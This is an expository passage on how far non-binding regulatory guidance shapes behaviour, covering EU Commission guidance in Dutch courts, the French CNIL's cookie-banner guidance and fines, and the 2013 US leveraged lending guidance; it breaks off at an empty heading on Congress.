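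The 95% acceptance rate reflects the influence of both soft law and a binding national duty, because a British statute required the authority to "have regard to" the Commission's statements. The authority did not consider itself bound to follow those statements, and said so in 6 of 15 decisions after the *Expedia* judgment. Still, it was less cautious than many judges. In a 2010 decision about the airline Flybe, for example, it used a passage of the dominance paper that had no basis in EU case law.

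In *Guidance documents of the European Commission in the Dutch legal order*, Van Dam (2020) studied how Commission guidance is used in the Netherlands in three fields: farm subsidies, nature protection under the Habitats Directive, and the free movement of EU citizens. She read legislation, policy rules and judgments, and interviewed officials and judges. Officials might treat guidance as binding, follow it unless they had reasons not to, use it as an optional aid, or not use it at all.

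An unpublished Commission working document recommended that land with more than fifty trees per hectare should not qualify for farm subsidies. The document stated that it was not binding, but the Dutch paying agency applied the limit strictly. In 2010 the Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal, one of the highest Dutch administrative courts, refused to treat the limit as binding. The court allowed the agency to start from the limit but required it to then apply the test in the EU regulation, which was whether a farmer could work the land in the same way as land without trees.

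By then the government had written the fifty-trees rule into a binding ministerial regulation. The tribunal ruled in 2013 that the agency still had to assess each parcel individually.

Officials were more selective in the other two fields. They generally treated the guidance on habitats as authoritative, but on free movement they took what they found useful. Part of the difference is probably financial, because the Commission audits farm subsidies and can refuse to finance payments that break EU rules. A paying agency that departs from the Commission's guidance therefore risks losing money.

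The Commission's computing threshold for modified AI models resembles the fifty-trees rule, because in both cases a guideline gives a number where the law sets a less precise test. The Dutch rulings suggest that courts would not uphold a decision based on the number alone, though none of these studies covers the AI Act.

Van Dam also reports that officials left guidance unused because it did not answer their question, newer case law had overtaken it, it merely repeated the legislation, or they did not know it existed. She found no trace of the Commission's collections of good practices from other countries. Officials gave these the least weight, and the Dutch authorities had often developed their own methods before the Commission published its examples. Guidance on AI incidents could also go unused if it appears after authorities and companies have built their procedures.

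### Where a company can challenge a national guideline

Dutch law gave farmers no direct action against the fifty-trees rule. They had to wait for a decision that applied it and then appeal. Other countries allow an earlier challenge. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Admissibility of court actions against 'soft' law measures* (2017), a note by its research department, compares thirteen legal systems as they stood in June 2017:

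| Challenge to a national authority's soft law | Countries |
| --- | --- |
| Direct action generally possible | Ireland, United Kingdom |
| Direct action possible in exceptional cases | Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Latvia, Romania, Slovakia, Sweden |
| Only indirectly, in a case about a binding decision | Netherlands, Spain (with an exception for central bank guidelines) |
| Not possible until a new law took effect in 2018 | Hungary |

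The exceptions can be broad. France's Conseil d'État allows challenges to non-binding texts that have considerable effects, particularly economic ones, or that are intended to influence their addressees' behaviour significantly. In Sweden, a municipal commission wrote to businesses urging them to stop selling certain products by a set date, and mentioned criminal penalties. The Supreme Administrative Court let the recipients challenge the letter even though it had no direct legal effects. The EU courts would probably have refused to hear both kinds of case, because a text must have binding legal effects to be challenged there.

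These routes concern texts by national authorities, so a company can use them to challenge EU guidance only if a national authority adopts it as its own policy, as the French banking supervisor did. Suppose the French and Dutch market surveillance authorities announced that they would apply the Commission's guidance on serious incidents. The company that makes the hiring software could probably challenge the French announcement immediately if it showed a direct interest. In the Netherlands, it would have to wait for a decision against it.

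### What citation counts can measure

A count of citations covers only disputes that reached a court or an authority. Suppose 900 of 1,000 companies follow a guideline as soon as it appears. An authority pursues 20 of the others, four of those cases go to court, and the judges reject the guideline in three of them. The rejection rate in court would be 75%, although 90% of companies had complied. If all 1,000 had complied, there would be no judgments to count.

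The counts should also be compared with the total number of cases. Georgieva cites an estimate of about 200 competition cases a year in Germany between 2000 and 2010. If that rate continued to the end of her study, her 40 German judgments are less than 2% of roughly 2,300 cases. Many of the other cases may have involved only national law or questions that no guideline addressed, so the low share doesn't mean that judges ignored guidelines in them. Rodger and Brook (2025), in *National judicial review of EU law enforcement*, describe a database that would allow a better calculation, at least for appeals against authorities' decisions. National teams coded all publicly available judgments reviewing how authorities applied the competition prohibitions between May 2004 and April 2021.

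How often courts mention guidelines also depends on what people have reason to litigate. Oana Ştefan's *European Competition Soft Law in European Courts* covers 155 EU-level judgments, orders and advocate generals' opinions, up to October 2007, that mention competition notices or guidelines. Of these, 57% mention the guidelines on fines or the notice on leniency for cartel members. Companies have an obvious reason to contest a large fine, so this share reflects which decisions they appeal more than which guidelines affect business most.

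It is harder to tell whether guidelines influenced a court when the court does not discuss them. In *Pierre Fabre*, the French competition authority had relied heavily on Commission guidelines when it acted against a cosmetics maker's ban on online sales. In 2011 the Court of Justice reached the same conclusion about the ban without discussing whether the guidelines were relevant. It may have found them persuasive, or it may have reached its view independently. Ştefan left cases of apparent silent agreement out of her study for this reason.

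Devine and Eliantonio tried to detect silent agreement by searching for vocabulary distinctive to each guideline. Both examples they found come from one decision about tobacco prices. In both, the authority cited judgments of the Court of Justice directly, so its officials may have taken the wording from those judgments rather than from the guidelines.

Searching legal texts for references to guidance can miss much of its influence, as the Dutch farm rules show. Van Dam found no explicit reference to Commission guidance in the ministerial regulation on direct payments or its policy rules, even though officials in this field treated guidance almost as law. By comparing the wording, she identified three provisions that matched guidance documents. Twelve later amendments to the regulation contained three explicit references, and five vaguer ones to the Commission's "view" or "requirements".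 The explanatory memorandum to the 2017 nature protection law has 48 references to two guidance documents, although the law itself has none. The interviews and decisions suggest that guidance mattered more for direct payments than for nature protection, the opposite of what a count of citations would indicate.

Interviews can reveal such hidden use, but they do not measure how far guidance achieves its aims. In her review of the comparative volume, van Dam writes that it closely examines the risks soft law poses to democracy and legal principles, but that the effectiveness of soft law remains "somewhat under-explored or taken for granted".

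## French cookie rules: guidelines, a deadline and fines

Judgments and interviews show how courts and officials use guidance, but not how many companies comply. Compliance is easier to count with cookie banners. EU law requires consent for tracking cookies, which are small files stored in a visitor's browser that let advertising companies follow the person from site to site. Many sites ask for this consent in a banner. Anyone can look at the banner, and web archives keep old copies, so researchers can measure what sites did before and after new guidance. The French data protection authority, the CNIL, published guidance on cookies in October 2020, gave sites until the end of March 2021 to comply, and backed it with orders and fines.

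### From the consent rule to the fines

The binding rule is Article 5(3) of the EU's ePrivacy Directive, which France transposed in Article 82 of its data protection act. Since a 2009 amendment, sites have needed consent before storing or reading cookies that are not strictly necessary. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) later tightened the definition of consent, which must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, but neither the directive nor the GDPR describes a cookie banner.

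| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 25 May 2018 | The GDPR starts to apply |
| 4 July 2019 | The CNIL adopts its first guidelines under the new definition |
| 14 January 2020 | It puts a draft recommendation out for consultation |
| 19 June 2020 | The Conseil d'État rules against part of the 2019 guidelines |
| 1 October 2020 | The CNIL publishes amended guidelines and the final recommendation |
| December 2020 | It fines Google and Amazon |
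| 31 March 2021 | The transition period ends |
| May to December 2021 | The CNIL sends three waves of orders to comply |
| 31 December 2021 | It fines Google and Facebook for making refusal harder than acceptance |

The CNIL's 2013 recommendation had accepted continued browsing as consent. The CNIL (2020) explained in a press release that the GDPR had made part of that text obsolete. In 2019 it announced that continued browsing would no longer count as consent, but that it would tolerate the practice until its new guidance was ready. The Conseil d'État upheld this tolerance in October 2019. The CNIL noted in a Q&A that it could still pursue serious breaches at any time.

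The CNIL uses guidelines to interpret the law and warn that it can punish breaches, and recommendations only to suggest practical ways to comply. The rapporteur public, who advises the judges of the Conseil d'État, explained this difference in the case about the 2019 guidelines.

Advertising associations had brought that case as a direct challenge, which French law allows. They objected to a general ban on cookie walls, which shut out visitors who refuse tracking. The court held that the CNIL could not derive such a ban from the directive and the GDPR alone. Rossi and Hémont (2023) point out in *Droit, consentement et « dark patterns »* that the court required a case-by-case assessment rather than approving every cookie wall. By 2021 some sites, such as the film site AlloCiné, were asking visitors to accept all trackers or pay.

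After the deadline, the CNIL carried out 125 online checks and issued 94 orders to comply, according to its *Evolution of practices on the Web regarding cookies* (2023). It closed these cases once the sites corrected their practices. The law firm Cooley reports in *French Data Protection Authority CNIL on a Hunt for Cookies* that about 60 of the organisations had not let visitors refuse cookies as easily as accept them. The CNIL went straight to sanctions against the largest companies because they must have known the rules. It imposed eight sanctions over cookies between 2020 and 2022, totalling €421 million.

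### What the guidance added to the law

The GDPR expressly requires that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it. In its guidelines, the CNIL applied the same standard to refusing consent. In its recommendation, it strongly advised sites to put the means of refusal on the same screen as the means of acceptance, and gave an example with two visually identical buttons (Bielova, Litvine and colleagues, 2024, *The Effect of Design Patterns on (Present and Future) Cookie Consent Decisions*). Sites could lawfully choose another design. The electronics retailer Fnac, for instance, used a small link labelled "continue without accepting".

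Other authorities read the law differently. The Italian authority wrote in its 2021 guidelines that a visitor's first action on a site "may never consist in refusing such consent". The French position was therefore only one possible reading of the directive, and companies could not have derived it from the text alone. French sanction decisions later confirmed that a banner must offer refusal on its first screen.

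### The CNIL's own evaluation

The CNIL planned from the start to measure the effect of its guidance. The polling company Ifop surveyed more than 1,000 French adults online in each of five waves between December 2019 and June 2022. The CNIL's laboratory also monitored the 1,000 most popular websites in France from January 2021 to August 2022. Its software, CookieViz, opened each site without clicking or scrolling and counted third-party cookies, which belong to companies other than the site and are often used for advertising.

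The table shows these results alongside those of Rossi and Hémont, who examined the 99 most visited sites in France by hand in 2020 and 2021.

| Measure | Before October 2020 | Transition period | After March 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Banners without equally easy refusal on the first screen (Rossi and Hémont) | 99% (mid-2020) | | 28% (mid-2021) |
| Sites setting more than six third-party cookies before any click (CNIL) | | 24% (January 2021) | 12% (August 2022) |
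| Sites setting none before any click (CNIL) | | 20% (January 2021) | 29% (August 2022) |
| People who know exactly what the recent rule changes are (CNIL survey) | | 44% (November 2020) | 52% (June 2022) |
| People who find the information on tracking companies sufficient (CNIL survey) | 24% (2019) | | 32% (June 2022) |

None of these series covers all three periods. The observatory's baseline dates from 20 January 2021, almost four months after the CNIL published the guidance and some weeks after it fined Google and Amazon. The observatory's data therefore can't show how much sites changed before the first large fines. The CNIL nonetheless concludes that its action reduced tracking. When it published the baseline, it cautioned that the counts don't establish whether any particular site complies, since some third-party cookies need no consent.

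The surveys have a baseline from before the guidance, but they only record what people say they know and do. In June 2022, 39% said they refused cookies and 59% said they accepted them. For a sample of 1,000, Ifop's *Les Français et la réglementation en matière de cookies* (2022) gives a margin of error of 1.8 points around a result of 10%. The margin is about 3 points around 50%, so a change between two waves is meaningful only if it exceeds about 4 points. Knowledge of the rules rose by 8 points, which is above that threshold, while the rise in acceptance of cookies for audience measurement, from 59% to 61%, is below it. Acceptance of targeted advertising rose from 44% to 52%, so clearer choices did not simply turn people against it.

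### Independent counts of banners

Rossi and Hémont found the largest change. In mid-2020, none of 90 banners met their criteria for presumed compliance, such as making refusal easy and not treating scrolling as consent. A year later, 54 of 89 (61%) did. The share of banners that treated continued browsing as consent fell from 63% to 8%.

Most of this change happened before the CNIL first fined anyone for making cookies harder to refuse than to accept, at the end of December 2021. But the second visit came after the fines of December 2020, which mainly concerned cookies placed without consent, and after the first orders of May 2021. Because the two visits were a year apart, we can't tell how many sites changed between October and December 2020, when only the guidance and the deadline were new.

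The newest and largest measurement study, *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026), found something different. It used web archives to reconstruct 11,364 sites in 30 countries at 25 points between September 2018 and September 2024. Among the 2,479 sites that had a banner throughout, the share that offered both acceptance and refusal rose from 2.9% to 30.7%. In France it reached 42%. One co-author works at the CNIL.

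In France, Dimova and colleagues saw no jump in compliance after the recommendation or the March 2021 deadline, but they did see one after the fines on Google and Facebook. By their count, 16% more French sites complied in March 2022, and a further 22% by September. This suggests that most sites waited until fines were issued, and appears to contradict the rapid change that Rossi and Hémont observed.

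The samples probably explain part of the difference. Rossi and Hémont chose the most visited sites, which were also the CNIL's main targets. Dimova and colleagues drew 500 French sites at random from a list of visited sites, and only 81 of them had a detectable banner throughout. Smaller sites may have had less reason to expect an inspection.

The two studies also measured different things. Dimova and colleagues counted a site as compliant if it offered refusal on any screen of the banner. In 2020, 58 of the 90 banners that Rossi and Hémont examined already had a "refuse all" button on the second screen. The CNIL had recommended moving that button to the first screen, but Dimova and colleagues' measure would not count that change. They also date the recommendation to January 2020, when only the draft existed. Their result is therefore better evidence that the fines mattered than that the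 guidance did not matter.

In a bachelor's thesis, *Measuring Evolution of Cookie Dialogues*, Sizonenko (2024) tried to date the changes more precisely by looking for the first appearance of a banner on 1,000 French sites between 2016 and 2021. New banners peaked around the start of the GDPR, the guidance of late 2020 and the fines that December. But in a manual check of sites with banners, the software had found the right date for only 37% of those drawn from the full list, which is too imprecise to separate events two months apart.

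In the latest figures, most sites still have no refusal option that the software could detect. The software missed many banners and sometimes misread their buttons, so the trend is more reliable than any single figure. In December 2024, the CNIL's *Dark Patterns in Cookie Banners* (2024) announced new orders against sites that offered refusal but hid it in a paragraph of text or displayed it far less prominently than acceptance. The CNIL judged these banners under Article 82 and in light of its guidelines and recommendation. In September 2025, it fined Google €325 million and the fashion retailer SHEIN €150 million. The CNIL's *Cookies and tracking devices* page presents these fines as a continuation of the plan it began in 2019.

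### Software suppliers and their defaults

Many sites rent their cookie banners from a consent management platform, a supplier such as OneTrust, Cookiebot or Didomi, whose software displays the banner and records the visitor's choice. Jha, Trevisan and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Policies and Consent Management Platforms*, followed the market from 2015 to 2023 and found such software on more than 40% of European websites. Dimova and colleagues attribute about 62% of this market in 2024 to three suppliers, though they may overcount Google's product.

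In a market this concentrated, a guideline could spread quickly. If the authority publishes an example with two equal buttons, a supplier that wants to keep its French customers might add a "refuse all" button to its standard template. Sites that use the template unchanged would receive the button with the next update, and new customers would receive it on installation. Thousands of sites would then comply because of one supplier's decision, including some whose owners have never heard of the guideline.

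There is little evidence that suppliers' default settings added refuse buttons on a large scale. If they had, nearly all of a supplier's customers should have had the button. In 2024, 55% of Cookiebot banners and 49% of OneTrust banners offered refusal, compared with 27% of banners on sites without a known supplier. The option also became more common at about the same pace on sites with and without a known supplier. Dimova and colleagues conclude that website owners made most of the changes.

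That conclusion may be slightly too strong. Owners can edit a template, so a better default could raise compliance but still leave it well below 100%. Cookiebot's largest improvement came between June 2020 and December 2021, before the wider shift of 2022. An early change of default could explain this, but so could careful owners choosing Cookiebot. Suppliers have a reason not to make their defaults more compliant, since their customers earn more from advertising when visitors consent, and some suppliers sell tools for raising the consent rate.

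The advertising industry's technical standard also changed in the same period. The Transparency and Consent Framework, published by the trade association IAB Europe, sets out how a banner records a visitor's choice and passes it to advertisers. Rossi and Hémont consider the move to version 2.0 a possible cause of the improvement in 2021, alongside decisions by courts and authorities. But IAB Europe left each site to interpret the law on consent, so the standard alone can't explain the new buttons.

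Rossi and Hémont found more uniformity among sites with the same owner. In 2020 the banner texts on the publisher Prisma Media's magazine sites were nearly identical, while texts from the same software supplier usually had little in common. Central legal departments may have standardized the texts, which would leave researchers with fewer independent observations than there are sites.

### Visible banners and hidden data flows

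A visitor, a campaign group or an inspector can spot a missing refuse button just by opening the page. Checking whether a refusal works takes software that reads the cookies and the traffic between the browser and other companies. An outsider can't check what happens to data once it has reached an advertiser's server. A site that fixes only its banner therefore removes the breach that others are most likely to notice, usually with a small design change.

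Suppose a visitor accepts tracking and later changes her mind. The site has to record the new choice, stop using the tracking cookies and inform the companies with which it shared her consent. Kancherla, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *Johnny Can't Revoke Consent Either*, tested all of this from within the EU between March and June 2024, on popular websites worldwide:

- Only 2.5% of the top sites offered no way to withdraw consent, although about a fifth made it harder than giving consent.
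- On 69 of 120 sites, or 57.5%, the advertising and analytics cookies remained after withdrawal.
- Of 136 sites using the industry standard, 22 still recorded consent after the visitor had withdrawn it.
- On 101 of the sites with consent software, companies that had received the consent were not told of the withdrawal.

Nearly every site thus had the visible part, but more than half failed on the cookies behind it. The problem is older than the French guidance. *Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?* (Matte, Bielova and Santos, 2019) found that 141 of 1,426 European sites registered consent before the visitor had chosen anything. In a closer test of 560 sites, 27 registered consent after an explicit refusal. These samples are too different from the 2024 ones to show a trend. Jha and colleagues found that more than half of the sites with consent software still set third-party cookies from possible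 trackers before the visitor agreed. They relied on visits from the United States, where some sites behave differently, and could not tell whether each cookie was used for tracking.

Specific guidance seems to have mattered as well as ease of checking. Kancherla and colleagues note that data protection authorities have set no specific requirements for telling third parties about withdrawn consent, so sites had less guidance on that point. The same may be true of visible features. The share of French banners that highlighted the "accept" button fell only from 67% in 2020 to 60.5% in 2021. Colour is as easy to check as a missing button, but the CNIL had set no requirement for it.

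Hidden practices can also improve when an authority makes them easy to check. Ordinary visitors cannot see the cookies that sites set before any click, but the CNIL's laboratory counted them, and the share of sites setting more than six halved while it monitored them. In August 2022, 71% of the sites still set at least one third-party cookie.

A refuse button on the first screen can change what most visitors choose, even if some sites then don't respect the choice. Jha and colleagues analysed more than 20 million choices recorded by one supplier, illow.io. Over 60% of visitors refused when they could do so with one click, whereas about 90% accepted when refusing took more clicks.

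### Guidance, deadline and fines as one package

The French case cannot show how websites would have responded to the final guidance alone, because the CNIL published it with a deadline and a threat of sanctions. By mid-2020, the 2019 guidelines had been public for almost a year and hardly any large site offered easy refusal, but the CNIL had told sites that it would temporarily tolerate one of the old practices.

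Private enforcement started at almost the same time. In May 2021 the Austrian privacy group noyb sent draft complaints to more than 500 sites across Europe, and by August 42% of the problems it had raised were gone. The threat of a formal complaint probably prompted these changes. According to *SoK* (2023), a review of research on internet privacy rules, only notifying sites that their banners break the law does not consistently improve the banners.

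Other countries might provide a comparison, since they had the same EU law but different national guidance. Dimova and colleagues found that the average share of banners with a refusal option had a correlation of 0.62 with whether a country's authority had published guidelines and 0.42 with its number of enforcement cases. Over the six years, the share averaged about 19% in the 12 countries with dated guidelines and 10% in the 10 countries with none.

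Those figures do not show that guidance had the larger effect. Austria and Belgium published their guidelines only in 2023, so most of the compliance in their averages came first. An active authority, or a public that cares about privacy, could produce both the guidelines and the better banners. Individual countries point in different directions:

| Country | National guidelines | Cookie cases | Total fines recorded | Banners with refusal, September 2024 |
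| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Denmark | 2020 | 15 | None | 61% |
| Slovakia | None | None | None | 43% |
| France | 2020 | 43 | €645 million | 42% |
| Greece | 2020 | 4 | €0.44 million | 21% |

Denmark's results suggest that large fines are not essential, and Greece's that guidelines alone may achieve little. Slovakia did as well as France with neither, probably because French fines also influenced sites in other countries. After France fined it, Google announced in April 2022 that it would redesign its banner throughout the EU, and smaller sites elsewhere may have copied it or feared similar action. Countries affected by the French fines are therefore not a clean control group. The percentages also come from small samples of 66 to 124 banners per country.

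Studies of timing offer stronger evidence for the effect of enforcement. *ConsentDiff at Scale* (2025), a nine-month audit of 2,400 domains inside and outside the EU, found that "reject all" buttons became 9.3 percentage points more common after enforcement events, with no sign of a different trend beforehand. Enforcement may still depend on guidance to influence other companies. The fines on Google and Facebook gave other sites a reason to act, and they could copy the CNIL's example of two equal buttons.

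## The 2013 US guidance on risky corporate loans

In March 2013, three US bank regulators published non-binding guidance on loans to companies with heavy debts. Large American banks are less able to wait and see whether a regulator will act than most French websites were with the CNIL, because government examiners inspect the banks regularly and can hold up their plans for growth. The regulators had issued a draft in 2012, and they added clarifications in 2014, so economists could check at which stage banks changed their lending.

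### Leveraged loans and the text of the guidance

A leveraged loan is a large loan to a company whose debts are high relative to its cash flow, so even a modest fall in earnings can leave the borrower unable to pay. Companies generally use these loans for one-time transactions, such as mergers or buyouts, according to *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act to Interagency Guidance on Leveraged Lending* (2017), a legal decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

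The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, wrote the guidance with the Federal Reserve Board and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The three agencies set out minimum expectations for how banks choose borrowers, value companies, rate the risk of loans and handle troubled loans. In most industries, they considered it a concern if a company's debt was more than six times its annual EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation), a rough measure of the cash a business generates. They also treated a borrower's ability to repay at least half of its total debt within five to seven years as evidence that it could carry the debt.

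Suppose a company has an EBITDA of $50 million, and a buyer wants it to take on $350 million of debt, seven times its earnings. At 8% interest, the company owes $28 million in interest in the first year. If taxes and new equipment take another $10 million a year and earnings stay flat, it can repay about $107 million in seven years. That is well short of half the debt, so the loan fails the repayment test as well as the leverage test.

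A bank could still lawfully make that loan. The binding rule required banks to operate safely and soundly, and the agencies could act against a bank only after an independent finding that it had done something unsafe or unsound. Exceeding six times earnings was not enough by itself to support that finding.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 2012 | The three agencies publish the proposed guidance |
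| March 2013 | They issue the final guidance |
| November 2014 | They publish answers to frequently asked questions (the FAQs) |
| October 2017 | GAO decides that the guidance is a "rule" that Congress should have received |
| December 2025 | The OCC and the FDIC withdraw the guidance and the FAQs |

### Banks changed their lending after the clarifications

In *Macroprudential policy and the revolving door of risk*, Kim, Plosser and Santos (2018) examined how this guidance affected banks and other lenders. Macroprudential policy aims to protect the financial system as a whole rather than individual banks. The study found that the guidance mainly affected large, closely supervised banks, and only after the agencies had issued what it calls "important clarifications".

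*Prudential policies and their impact on credit in the United States* points to the same date. It examines term loans (borrowed as a lump sum and repaid on a schedule) to companies with credit ratings below investment grade. The share of these loans fell notably at regulated banks after the FAQs. This alone doesn't prove that banks made fewer risky loans, because the share could also fall if other lending grew. The two studies also describe the affected group differently, since Kim and colleagues attribute most of the effect to the largest and most closely watched banks.

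That timing makes it hard to date the effect of guidance from its publication. Large banks had seen the draft in 2012 and had the final text for about twenty months before the FAQs came out, and their lawyers had almost certainly read it. A researcher who stopped measuring in October 2014 would probably have concluded that the guidance had failed, while one who compared 2012 with 2016 would have found an effect and might have attributed it to the March 2013 text.

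Banks may have delayed because they were unsure which loans the agencies meant. Even in 2025, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, the OCC and the FDIC criticised the guidance as so broad that it captured loans to investment-grade companies, which it was not meant to cover. Banks may also have waited until the FAQs convinced them that the agencies were serious. Or each bank may have been reluctant to turn down profitable deals until it expected examiners to hold its competitors to the same standard.

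Private supervision is harder to rule out as a cause. Examiners were in contact with these banks throughout, and an agency that publishes clarifications on a subject is likely to raise it in examinations too. Lending data alone can't separate the effect of the published answers from the effect of those conversations. The most closely supervised banks reacted most, which suggests that supervision caused much of the response.

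### Other lenders took over the business

When the banks pulled back, leveraged lending moved to nonbanks, such as investment funds, which take no deposits and largely operate outside bank supervision. Kim and colleagues did not find that nonbanks had laxer lending policies than banks, but they found that nonbanks borrowed more from banks after the guidance, "possibly" to finance their growing leveraged lending. That link is uncertain because researchers can't tell from a rise in a fund's borrowing which of its loans the money paid for.

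Suppose the bank in the earlier example refuses the $350 million loan, and a fund makes it instead, using $150 million from its investors and $200 million borrowed from the same bank. If the company fails and the fund recovers $210 million, the bank is repaid in full and the investors lose $140 million. If the fund recovers only $150 million, the investors lose their whole investment and the bank loses $50 million.

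With a direct loan, the bank would have lost $140 million in the first case and $200 million in the second. Lending to a fund instead makes the bank safer, but it still has money at stake in a company whose debts are seven times its earnings. The bank's examiners now see a loan to a fund and have less power to find out how the fund chose its borrowers.

This shift also distorts estimates of the guidance's effect. Suppose banks made $100 billion of leveraged loans before the guidance and $80 billion after it, while nonbanks went from $40 billion to $60 billion. A researcher who used nonbanks as the comparison group would calculate (80 − 100) − (60 − 40) = −40, a fall of $40 billion. Banks actually cut only $20 billion, and total lending did not change. The estimate is too large because the comparison group picked up the business that the banks gave up.

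How well the guidance worked therefore depends on what the agencies wanted from it. American Banker's *6 policy responses to leveraged lending fears* (2019) quoted Joseph Otting, the head of the OCC, as saying in 2018 that banks had "really kind of stayed on the rails" with leveraged lending. But in May 2019 the Federal Reserve concluded that corporate debt had grown since the financial crisis, mostly among the least creditworthy borrowers. By then, observers attributed most of the risk to nonbanks, and American Banker noted that it was unclear which agency would be responsible for responding.

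### Why banks follow guidance they could ignore

The best evidence on banks' motives comes from interviews. Nicholas Parrillo's *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019) draws on interviews with 135 people across eight areas of US regulation, including drugs, pollution, workplace safety and banking. Parrillo, a law professor at Yale, spoke to most of them for 60 to 90 minutes from September 2016 to July 2017. About a quarter of the 135 worked for the agencies and almost half worked in industry. Most of the others came from campaign groups and unions.

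Parrillo started with well-connected people, asked them who else knew the subject from experience, and then asked the people they named the same question. This method finds informed insiders but not a random sample, so the interviews can't be used to estimate what percentage of firms follow guidance. Only 4% to 11% of the interviewees, or roughly 5 to 15 people, were experts on the banking agencies. Their accounts are better evidence of how the pressure works than of how strong it is.

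Banks face all four sources of pressure that Parrillo identifies: the need for official approvals, a continuing relationship with the regulator, staff whose job is compliance, and the cost of an enforcement case.

Examiners typically spend several weeks at a bank every one to three years, and they work at the largest banks all year. They can read any internal document and interview any employee. If they find weaknesses and the bank responds badly, the agency may lower the bank's confidential rating, which can make it harder for the bank to get permission to open branches or merge. Several agencies often supervise the same bank and support each other's demands. In one case, a bank disputed the demands of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency refused to let the bank grow until it settled.

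The rules are so complicated that no bank complies with all of them all the time. Banks therefore want examiners to treat their mistakes as honest ones, and following guidance helps earn that trust. A former senior Federal Reserve official advised banks never to tell an examiner that a text was "only guidance", and to follow guidance unless they had a compelling reason not to. This advice amounts to an informal version of the comply-or-explain system that European supervisors use openly. Another interviewee recalled that when an examiner criticised a bank on the basis of an article he had written in a Federal Reserve magazine, the bank thought it better not to argue.

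Banks will resist guidance if enough money is at stake. An interviewee who had worked in consumer finance thought that a business line worth $10 million or $20 million would not justify antagonising a regulator, but one worth $100 million might. Leveraged lending was probably worth far more than that to the largest banks, which may help explain why they reacted little to the 2013 guidance until the agencies followed it up.

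The need for approvals has its strongest effect in drug regulation. A company can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, and the necessary studies can cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. A company that departs from FDA guidance on study design risks learning only after paying for the studies that the agency won't accept them. A trade association official told Parrillo that companies seeking approval almost always follow even draft guidance, because it shows the agency's latest thinking.

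Drug makers respond to drafts differently than banks did in 2012, probably because a drug maker needs approval for the very product the draft concerns, while a bank needs no advance permission for an individual loan. Banks need approval for mergers and new branches, so the consequences of ignoring a draft on lending are less direct. Whether companies act on drafts probably depends a good deal on what they need from the agency in the next year or two.

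An agency's power to delay approval matters as well as its power to refuse it. Car makers can't ship a new model until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) certifies its emissions, and a year's delay can let a competitor get ahead. A paper mill that applies on time to renew its air pollution permit can keep operating under the old one while the EPA decides. A former senior EPA official said this lets mills push back against the agency in a way that car makers won't.

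The person at a company who decides whether to follow a guideline is often not a lawyer. Many companies have built large compliance departments since 1991, when federal sentencing guidelines began to encourage compliance programmes. The former Federal Reserve official said that compliance officers usually add whatever appears in an agency bulletin to their internal policies, and that many "don't care" whether it comes from guidance or a binding rule; they want to know what they have to do. Regulatory affairs staff at drug companies, who deal with the FDA, have a similar outlook. A former FDA lawyer said they regard disagreement with the agency as failure.

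Specialist staff don't always defer in this way. Safety experts at large industrial companies often know more about their own hazards than the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety, and some are openly frustrated with its guidance.

A company's fear of an enforcement case depends on how likely the agency is to notice a departure from the guidance, what the proceedings would cost, how likely the company is to lose, and how severe the penalty would be. An executive at a drug manufacturer described multiplying the probability of enforcement by the damage to the business, then comparing the result with the benefit of ignoring the guidance. The proceedings alone can deter a company, because legal bills, distracted managers and bad publicity cost money even if it wins.

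Scores of interviewees discussed why companies follow guidance, but only four mentioned that judges might defer to the agency's reading of the law. Parrillo suggests that a court judgment is too remote to influence a company's initial decision about whether to comply, because the agency may never notice the conduct and most companies would settle before a judge heard the case. American and EU courts treat guidance differently, so this finding may not apply directly to the EU. It is still a reason to doubt that judges' duties explain most of guidance's practical effect.

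### Whether agencies mean to coerce

Critics have long accused US agencies of using guidance to avoid the slower process of making binding rules, which requires them to publish a proposal and consider public comments. In an influential 1992 article, the legal scholar Robert Anthony argued that agencies often did this deliberately.

Parrillo agrees that companies often have no practical choice, but disagrees about the cause. Congress created the approvals, inspections and penalties, which put pressure on companies whatever the official who wrote the guidance intended. Officials are also often unwilling to make exceptions, even though non-binding guidance is supposed to allow them. If an agency lets one company depart from the guidance, its competitors complain of unfair treatment or ask for the same exception. Assessing each request and explaining the answer takes staff time that many agencies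 don't have.

The disagreement matters for remedies because, if bad faith were the problem, an agency could solve much of it by stating clearly that its guidance is not binding. But the leveraged lending guidance stated that it was not a rule, and large banks eventually adjusted to it anyway. This fits Parrillo's account, in which such a disclaimer does not change a bank's next examination or merger application.

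His account relies heavily on what officials and former officials said about themselves. Of the 100 people he interviewed outside the agencies, 58 had once worked in one. Current and former officials may well underestimate how often an agency chooses guidance because it expects companies to obey. But industry interviewees described much the same pressures, which makes it less likely that the officials invented them.

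### Where the pressure is weak

If these pressures explain compliance, guidance should have less effect where they are missing. Parrillo looked at several such areas:

- OSHA approves nothing in advance and has so few inspectors that the average workplace can expect a visit about once a century. A former regional official said that the average construction company or manufacturer followed its guidance "not at all". Large companies paid more attention.
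- The Federal Trade Commission's consumer protection staff brought about 25 slow lawsuits against debt-settlement scams, but many others continued. A former director said that the industry changed only after the Commission adopted a binding rule, which made cases quick to win.
- The CFPB supervises about 150 banks and more than 15,000 nonbanks, such as payday lenders and debt collectors. The banks generally read its guidance and act on it. Many nonbanks hope the agency will never find them.

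The contrast at the CFPB is the most useful for understanding leveraged lending, because the agency's guidance affected banks and nonbanks differently. Nonbanks don't need federal permission to merge or open branches, many are never examined, and fewer have full-time compliance staff. Large nonbanks that expected an examination behaved more like banks. The CFPB's nonbanks serve consumers, unlike the funds that finance corporate buyouts. But those funds also don't need a bank examiner's goodwill, so they were freer to take deals that large banks had started to refuse.

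### Congress and the withdrawal of the guidance

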